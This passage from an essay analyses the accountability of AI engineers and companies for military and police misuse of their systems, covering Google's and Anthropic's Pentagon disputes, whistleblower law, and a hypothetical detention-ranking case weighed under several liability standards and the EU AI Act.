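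Google's contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful government use of its models. It also says that the Pentagon should not use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews. The contract therefore seems to permit both uses with such oversight. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote that Google had accepted that it could not veto the government's uses (Fortune, 2026).

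Turner had tried to stop the deal from inside. He drafted stricter contract terms and sent them to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed them to policy staff, but they had no effect before Google signed. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Turner says he may have made the Pentagon hesitate. He also criticised colleagues who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and then stayed. One of them, Jeff Dean, later left, but Turner says no public information links his departure to the contract. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director had already resigned in June over the company's military contracts.

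Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She formally resigned on 20 October. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had resigned earlier that month because he thought Google's oversight of military and classified uses was inadequate. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, offers staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation.

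Google's employees had signed a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company, so Liguori risked a lawsuit as well as giving up her job. The Pentagon contract remained in place, but in early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against former employees who criticise it. OpenAI had made a similar concession in 2024. Google's promise makes it safer for others to speak after leaving, but it covers criticism and may not protect someone who reveals confidential documents.

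### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic itself refused the Pentagon's terms, so its staff did not have to defy their managers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law.

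Anthropic's refusal was narrow. Its terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, and its ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. The limits were also hard to enforce, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against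 Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though she said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeal court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

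In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

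By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. The replaceability argument therefore describes the outcome fairly well, since the Pentagon could use other suppliers. But replacing Claude took months, and Anthropic said the dispute might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If the other large suppliers had also refused, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice.

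### Reasons for doing the work

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military relies on should not keep control over lawful uses. This is a good objection to a company that cuts off a service in the middle of an operation, but a weaker one to a company that states its limits in advance and offers to help the customer switch, as Amodei repeatedly did.

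"Lawful" is also a lower standard than it sounds, because a government can lawfully buy and combine data on millions of people under statutes that predate AI, and the result may still breach human rights law.

Many people in the industry regard defence work as a duty. In June 2025 four current or former technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, joined the US Army Reserve as officers. In 2018 Microsoft's Brad Smith wrote that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, and that employees who objected could ask to move to another team. In These Times, which sympathises with the protesters, acknowledges that they are a small fraction of the workforce, but employees who stay silent do not necessarily agree with their managers.

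An engineer who builds air defences for a city under bombardment, or software that helps police find a kidnapped child, can reasonably think that refusing would be wrong. Their conscience deserves as much respect as a protester's. But a duty to help the police doesn't extend to helping them persecute a minority.

Smith's offer of a transfer is a sensible compromise for an objector, who keeps a salary without working on the project. It doesn't help the people under surveillance if a colleague takes over the work. It also depends on the manager's goodwill unless the law protects the refusal.

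### Legal protection

No general law in the United States or Britain lets an employee refuse lawful work on moral grounds and keep the job. The main protections are for people who refuse to break the law or who report wrongdoing:

| Jurisdiction | Refusing work | Reporting wrongdoing | Measures specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Many states protect people who refuse to break the law | Defence contractors' staff can report to Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials | California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026; a federal bill introduced in May 2025 |
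| United Kingdom | No general right to refuse lawful work | The Employment Rights Act protects certain disclosures in the public interest | None; the general law applies |
| European Union | Mostly a matter for national law | A 2019 directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields | Reports of AI Act breaches covered since August 2026 |

California law forbids employers from retaliating against an engineer who refuses to add a search by religion to a police database, if adding it would break a statute or regulation. An engineer who objects only on moral grounds has much less protection, because most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

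Religious objectors have more protection, because American employers must try to accommodate them unless this would cause substantial hardship. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness had left a factory after it transferred him to making tank turrets. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to unemployment benefits, but he did not get his job back.

California's AI law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes lawful federal activity, so the law would rarely help someone who objects to surveillance. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a wider range of AI dangers and breaches of federal law, but Congress had not passed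 it by the end of 2025.

British law suits a case like Nimbus better in one respect, because it can protect a disclosure about wrongdoing abroad. The employee must reasonably believe that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a similar wrong, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The conditions are stricter for telling a newspaper than for telling the employer or a regulator. A contract cannot block a protected disclosure, so Google's lifetime clause could not have stopped one. But the law protects disclosures of information, so it would not cover Liguori's criticism that her employer had become a force for harm.

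The EU's AI Act bans certain practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. An engineer who reports a police supplier for doing this should now have protection. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an engineer who reports a targeting system would need another legal basis for protection.

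Secrecy law limits all these protections. In Britain, whistleblowers lose protection if their disclosure is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence. American courts do not accept that defence under the Espionage Act either. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who had later worked for a defence contractor, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter classified documents about drone strikes.

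People with access to classified information can still use authorised channels, including inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. Like the reporting rules in professional codes, these channels sometimes require people to complain about a government to its own officials. Congress is more independent of the Pentagon than an inspector general inside it, but a junior engineer may not know which committee can lawfully receive the information.

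### What a warning changes

Before the protests at Microsoft, an Azure engineer could honestly say, as Nasr did, that they had no idea who was using the service. An engineer who has since read a detailed report about Unit 8200 can no longer honestly say this. If they maintain the storage that the unit uses, having read the report also gives them a moral duty to ask what the unit keeps there.

A warning is only an allegation, so a court applying the knowledge test would ask whether the engineer believed it and how precise it was. A message that names the unit and the feature it uses is much stronger evidence than a slogan on a placard. Refusing to open the message might count as wilful blindness.

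How much Liguori's letter counts against a recipient also depends on the recipient's job. Colleagues who worked on electricity grids and similar projects learned about Nimbus from the letter, but that did not make them contributors to it. The letter would count much more against an engineer who kept the face detection tools running for Israeli ministries, or a manager with the power to question the contract.

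Engineers who protest in writing that a system is helping to persecute people but go on improving it create evidence against themselves, because the protest proves they knew. Resigning ends their contribution but does not excuse help they knowingly gave earlier.

Classified contracts make specific warnings less likely. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon uses its AI, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. An ordinary engineer may have no way to find out how the military uses the system. An executive who agrees to these terms has a weaker excuse, because they could have demanded an independent audit before signing. An auditor with a security clearance could check for abuse without publishing details that may need to stay secret to protect military operations.

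### People who cannot afford to leave

Most publicly known refusals come from well-paid staff at rich companies in the United States and Britain. Liguori could stop working for almost six months before she resigned. A contractor without paid leave could not do that, and an engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country soon after losing the job. The programmers who wrote the Xinjiang app would have risked far more by protesting in public, and it is not publicly known whether any of them refused.

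Quiet refusals are also missing from press accounts, because an engineer who turns down a job at a surveillance firm, or persuades a manager to reassign them, has no reason to call a reporter. These refusals may be more common than public resignations and succeed more often, but nobody has counted them.

Blame depends on the alternatives a person realistically had, so it would be unfair to blame everyone who stayed at Google for not doing what Liguori did.

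## Possible standards for AI developers and how enforceable they are

A legal standard has to settle in advance which of the people who stay in such jobs a court or regulator may punish. Lawmakers and professional bodies could hold AI developers to any of five standards:

- Under a purpose standard, developers are liable only if they acted in order to make a crime easier.
- Under a knowledge standard, they are liable if they knew that their work would help with a crime and it had a substantial effect on that crime.
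- Under a standard of wilful blindness or recklessness, they are liable if they suspected a crime and deliberately avoided finding out, or if they saw a serious and unjustified risk of helping with one and went ahead.
- Under a negligence standard, they are liable if they skipped checks that a reasonable person in the same job would have made and that would have revealed the danger.
- Under a duty to refuse, they break a professional rule by doing any work on a published list, whatever they wanted and whether or not anyone comes to harm.

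Courts already apply the purpose and knowledge standards to people who assist in crimes, and some national courts accept a lower standard. Software engineers have no list of forbidden projects, but psychologists have a similar rule in the American Psychological Association's ban on taking part in national security interrogations.

### One sale and four people

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a police force a system that ranks residents by how urgently officers should detain them. The system runs on a general-purpose model that one of the company's researchers trained two years earlier with no particular customer in mind. The police later ask for a new label, "dissident", and an engineer adds it. The engineer realises that officers will detain people for their politics but has heard nothing about torture.

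In May a human rights group reports that the force tortures detainees. A manager reads the report, believes it, and approves delivery in June. The chief executive signed the contract a year ago and could still cancel it. After seeing a headline about the report, the executive tells staff to send anything further on the subject to the legal department. Officers then use the ranking to detain 500 people, and interrogators torture 60 of them. The detentions and the torture are part of a systematic attack on the government's critics, so both are crimes against humanity.

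The list of work that engineers have a duty to refuse is assumed here to cover designing, adapting or approving a system that selects people for detention by their politics, religion or ethnicity.

| Standard | Researcher | Engineer | Manager | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Knowledge | No | Detentions yes, torture disputed | Probably yes | Disputed |
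| Wilful blindness or recklessness | No | Detentions yes, torture disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | No | Detentions yes, torture disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to refuse | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The researcher, who knew nothing about this customer and had no reason to ask, would not be liable under any of these standards. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could change that. Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Christine Carpenter to apply it to AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous", meaning that even reasonable care cannot remove the danger. If lawmakers extended such a rule to everyone who contributed to this system, the researcher could be liable and could have avoided it only by not training the model.

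The engineer's purpose is open to dispute. A court could infer that the engineer meant to help find critics of the government, because the label has hardly any other use. But the engineer did the work on request and for a salary, which is not enough to establish purpose under the stricter reading.

It is harder to decide whether the engineer knew about the torture. The Yugoslavia tribunal did not require a helper to know exactly which of several probable crimes would follow, but the trial judge in the Cisco case thought a supplier could expect arrests without knowing about torture. It seems fairest to convict the engineer over the detentions, which the engineer understood, and not over the torture unless messages or other evidence show that the engineer knew about it. Recklessness would require proof that the engineer at least saw a serious risk of torture. Negligence would require proof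 that a check in March, before the report existed, could have revealed that risk. Older reports about the same force would make negligence much easier to prove.

The manager could argue that the May report described past torture and that the publicity might have made the police stop. This could matter at the ICC, which generally requires near certainty that the crime would occur, but it is a poor excuse for someone who never tried to find out whether the torture had stopped. The manager could also argue that the software chose whom to detain and played no part in what happened in the cells. But most of the 60 victims would probably not have been in those cells without the software's ranking, so the ranking had a substantial effect on their torture.

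The chief executive avoided learning the details. Some national courts would treat that as knowledge, but the Rome Statute does not expressly do so. A prosecutor could instead rely on superior responsibility, since the manager was a subordinate and the executive had disregarded a clear warning. The duty to refuse is harder to apply because the executive signed the contract before the label existed. Signing breached that duty only if the police had already said they would select people by their politics. Otherwise, the earliest breach came when the executive knew of the label and let the delivery go ahead.

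The negligence standard needs some measure of what counts as a reasonable check. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947:

B < P × L

A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss. Reading the report would have taken the chief executive perhaps an hour. If reading it had a one-in-ten chance of leading to cancellation, and cancellation would have prevented all the torture, that hour would on average have spared six people from torture. If the researcher's model had 10,000 customers and each took an hour to check, checking them all would have taken the researcher about five working years, and most checks would have found nothing.

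### Three changes to the facts

Assume first that the engineer never touched the label and only keeps the system running. Under the knowledge standard, the verdict depends on what the engineer has learned about the detentions and how much the police rely on that maintenance. If officers detain 500 people in ten weeks, an engineer who knowingly ends a week-long outage may make about 50 detentions possible, unless the officers could have used paper lists instead. Replacing a disk on a server that many customers share contributes much less. Under the duty to refuse, the engineer is no longer liable, because its list does not mention maintenance. Adding maintenance to the list would close this gap, but it would also make the person who replaces the disk liable.

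In another version, the country's parliament has passed a law that lets officers detain members of the opposition. This doesn't help the manager, because no domestic law can make torture lawful under international law. It makes the engineer more sympathetic but gives them little defence, since someone who knows the facts of a persecution is not normally excused for thinking it was legal. The law does make a trial less likely, because local prosecutors have no case over the detentions and many countries will extradite people only for conduct that is criminal in both places. It also affects whether the engineer was negligent, because they might reasonably trust a local lawyer's opinion that the detentions are legal. The duty to refuse still applies, because the list covers systems based on what they do, regardless of local law.

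The result changes most if the company published the model for anyone to download and the police built the ranking themselves. In that case, no engineer or manager at the company dealt with the police. The only people left to hold accountable are the researcher and the executive who approved the release, and neither knew of this customer. Recklessness would depend on whether the risk was unjustified, so a court would have to weigh foreseeable abuse by police forces against the model's benefits to everyone else. That is difficult for a judge to weigh, and the benefits of a general model will usually seem greater. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off the police after reading the May report, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to take more care before release, but it is not evidence that the executive knowingly helped to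 torture anyone.

### What each standard would take to enforce

| Standard | Who could act | Most useful evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | ICC and national criminal courts | Messages or bonus terms showing that the person wanted the detentions | Most suppliers only want to be paid |
| Knowledge | National criminal courts, and the ICC when a group commits the crime | Tickets, messages, proof that someone read the report | Secrecy and jurisdiction |
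| Wilful blindness or recklessness | National courts whose law accepts either | Ignored warnings, orders to keep reports away | Probably too little for the ICC |
| Negligence | Civil courts and regulators | The contract and the record of checks | Often no legal duty to the people harmed |
| Duty to refuse | A licensing board or regulator | The label in the code, the commit log, the signed approval | Most programmers have no licence |

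Software companies keep unusually good records of who did what. In the invented case, investigators could use the ticket to learn what the police had asked for, and the commit log (the dated history of code changes) to learn which account added the label. The manager's messages might show that people had discussed the report before delivery. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest that digital logs and audits could help investigators trace conduct to individuals, but add that the practical effects are not well understood.

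Records can also be misleading or missing. Scharf and Bazzy warn that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked at the critical moment if it has changed since. Prosecutors would need a copy of the version that the manager approved in June, not the one the police are using when the case opens. They would also have to prove that the files are genuine. According to ASIL, the ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes treats collecting and authenticating digital evidence as a particular challenge.

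Outsiders rarely see any of these records without a search, a court order or a leak. When a company supplies its own country's police, the officers who would have to search its offices may work for the customer. The government can classify the contract, and its prosecutors can decline to open a case. This obstacle affects all five standards, so a stricter standard is unlikely to achieve much in a country where the government is running the persecution.

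Foreign courts are the main alternative. Some can use universal jurisdiction, which lets a national court try certain grave crimes wherever they took place. Gauld, in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict*, expects progress to come from countries with the political will to pass such laws, and accepts that the result will be fragmented. In practice, the courts usually also need the suspect to be somewhere they can be arrested. An engineer who never leaves their home country therefore has almost no risk of arrest, though a chief executive who attends trade fairs in Europe has some.

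The ICC prosecutor may contact a company, an executive or an employee directly and put them "on notice" of their alleged involvement in a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025). This takes fewer resources than a trial. Its aims include encouraging them to stop and preventing them from later claiming to be innocent owners of the proceeds.

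A letter of this kind would have been useful in June. It would not have proved that the police were torturing anyone, but the chief executive could hardly have passed it to the legal department and claimed to know nothing. Such notice makes the knowledge standard easier to enforce without changing the law. It also gives a dishonest company time to delete files, so the prosecutor would want to secure the evidence first. The office also has to know whom to write to, which usually requires a source inside the company.

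### Ignorance and the choice of standard

Under the knowledge standard, people who do not read reports about their customers are safer from liability than people who do, and notice only partly corrects this. Scharf and Bazzy argue that accessory liability would remove this incentive to stay ignorant. However, the provision they rely on, Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, still requires knowledge, so ignorance would remain a defence.

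Companies also have a strong incentive not to test whether their software mistakes civilians for lawful targets. Chatham House sees limited scope for individual responsibility under international criminal law when people are unaware that their weapon makes this mistake, and a company's staff are more likely to remain unaware if it never tests for it.

Recklessness deals with part of this problem, because it requires only that the accused saw the risk. It would cover the manager even if they had half believed the report. Wilful blindness is narrower and seems well suited to the chief executive, whose instruction to staff is itself the evidence. Neither standard would cover someone who honestly never thought about the matter.

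International courts do not generally accept negligence as a basis for liability for war crimes. Coco also points out that manufacturers of autonomous weapons do not typically owe a duty of care to the soldiers who use them or the people they are used against. A legislature would have to create such a duty for suppliers of detention systems, and suppliers to the US government might still claim some of its immunity. Bo and colleagues recommend that states specify the standards of intent, knowledge and care they expect of each person involved in developing or using an autonomous weapon. Specifying such standards would also help for detention systems, since nobody has settled what a reasonable engineer should check before adding a label.

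Carelessness is also a weak reason to imprison someone for torture. Scharf and Bazzy report that critics of the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, under which people can be convicted of foreseeable crimes committed by others, call it "guilt by association". Imprisoning a negligent engineer for what interrogators did would deserve the same criticism. Fines, damages or a ban on selling to police forces would be more proportionate.

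A breach of the duty to refuse is the easiest to prove. A regulator could establish it from the label and the commit log without finding a victim, and could act before the police detained anyone. The duty does not cover work that is not on the list. If the police asked for the label "priority group C", the regulator would have to prove what it meant, and would again have to look for messages as evidence.

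### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans selling certain AI systems on the EU market, putting them into service or using them. The bans apply mainly to companies and public bodies, not to their employees. Andrews's *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect* lists the original bans, which include social scoring, criminal prediction software, and face recognition databases built by scraping images from the internet. An amendment published in July 2026 added two more, which take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

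Whether the list covers the invented system depends on technical details. The ban on crime prediction applies to assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, so the police might avoid it by adding criminal records. Another clause bans sorting people by political opinions inferred from biometric data, such as their faces, but not from phone records or social media posts. A regulator's best argument may be that the ranking is social scoring, since it grades people by their behaviour and leads to treatment disproportionate to what they did.

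The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary policing does not count as national security, so the exemption should not cover a system that police and intelligence services share. But a government could give the ranking to its domestic intelligence service alone and argue that the Act no longer applies, even though the people on the list would face the same danger of detention. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who builds it, so it also covers private suppliers.

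The bans also have a geographical limit. A French company that sells the system only to a police force in Asia does not place it on the EU market, so Article 5 probably does not prohibit the sale. The company might need an export licence under a different law.

*EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, an online guide, puts the maximum fine on a company for a banned practice at €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the company in the invented case had a turnover of €300 million, 7 per cent would be €21 million, so the maximum would be €35 million. A fine of that size could be less than the profit on a big national police contract. The authorities can also order the company to withdraw the system, which would probably matter more to the people on the list.

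The Act imposes these fines on businesses and others that provide, sell or use AI systems. A sole trader can count as a provider, but an employee ordinarily cannot. The engineer, the manager and the chief executive would therefore pay nothing under the Act itself, whatever they knew. This protects junior staff from paying for a company's decision, but it also lets a chief executive treat the fine as a business cost that shareholders will bear.

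Enforcement of the bans began on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the original ones took effect. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office handles systems from companies that also made the underlying general model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. The company in the invented case trained its own model, so the AI Office would be in charge. That is an advantage if the national authorities answer to the same government as the police. A company that built the same ranking on somebody else's model would usually deal with the national authority.

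In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for countries to designate their national authorities, the European Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Two months later, the Commission wrote in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that countries were still designating their authorities.

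The AI Office can get evidence that victims and journalists cannot. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the office's powers over providers of general-purpose models, which include demanding documents and access to the models for testing. Providers face separate fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, which the engineer could use to send the ticket.

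Many police systems that Article 5 does not ban fall into the Act's high-risk category. Their suppliers will have to meet requirements on testing, human oversight and automatic logs, and the logs would be useful to investigators. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for many systems to 2027 and 2028.

The history of the EU's list of AI bans suggests how a professional duty to refuse might develop. The Commission received 547 responses to a consultation in 2025, and slightly more than a tenth of them proposed further bans. It considered a ban on AI for managing migration but did not think such systems met the threshold for a ban. Only new legislation can change the list. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change it, yet the EU added two bans in July 2026. Such a list can evidently grow quickly when governments agree, but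 they are unlikely to ban tools they want for their own police or border guards.

### Scapegoats and managers

The evidence in the invented case is strongest against the person with the least power. The commit log contains the engineer's name, the date and the exact change. The manager may have approved delivery in a phone call, and the chief executive took care to leave little in writing. The company also controls the records, so it could give prosecutors the engineer's ticket and hold back notes of the meeting where managers accepted the request. If a court convicted only the engineer, it would punish one guilty person without examining the decision to sell.

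Prosecutors would do better to start with the contract and work downwards, asking who could have stopped the sale, than to excuse everyone below a certain rank, which would be too crude. Regulators could require companies to name the person who approves each police feature and keep the record for, say, ten years. An engineer who objected in writing and then stopped work should have a defence for anything that happened afterwards. If objecting also entitled engineers to a transfer, this protection would matter most to those who cannot afford to resign.

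Standards for developers could also deter legitimate work. Police use similar ranking tools to search for missing children, and those tools need good engineers too. If 1,000 engineers worked on police software and ten of them knowingly helped with persecution, a regulator that investigated them all and judged 95 per cent of cases correctly would punish nine or ten of the guilty and about 50 of the innocent. Real prosecutors choose their cases, so a smaller share of those punished would be innocent, but a vague negligence standard encourages prosecutors to pursue more engineers.

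The knowledge standard would deter some of the most useful people. An auditor who tests the ranking for political bias learns more about the police than the programmers do, and so would be easier to convict if the work continues. A prudent auditor would therefore avoid police customers. To prevent this, lawmakers could protect auditors who report what they find and who do not improve the system's ability to identify dissidents.

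Deterrence is sometimes desirable. If engineers refuse to add a "dissident" label because they fear prosecution, the law is working as intended. A published list helps because engineers can read it before they start, instead of guessing what a court will later call reasonable.

Limiting liability to managers would remove some of these problems. American food law provides a precedent in *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended any harm, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. He was fined $250. Coco notes a debate about whether superior responsibility should similarly be an offence of failing to act. Such an offence could grow into a broader duty to prevent certain crimes, but Coco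 says this would require significant legal development.

In the invented case, a managers-only rule would apply to the manager and the chief executive, who together could have stopped the delivery. It would protect junior staff from negligence claims over information they never had. It would also be easier to enforce, because a company's managers are easier to identify than its programmers.

But the rule would excuse an engineer who knew what the label was for, or one who proposed it to the police. It would have excused Kurt Prüfer, who suggested heating a gas chamber, because he was neither an owner nor a director of his firm. Companies could also avoid the rule by giving the power of approval to someone with a senior title but no real authority, who would then be the scapegoat.

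The managers-only rule therefore makes sense for negligence, where the people liable should be those with the power to demand contracts, read reports and cancel a sale. It makes much less sense when an engineer knowingly helps. If a prosecutor proves that an engineer knew the police would use a label to detain people for their politics, the engineer's rank is a reason to reduce the sentence but not to acquit.
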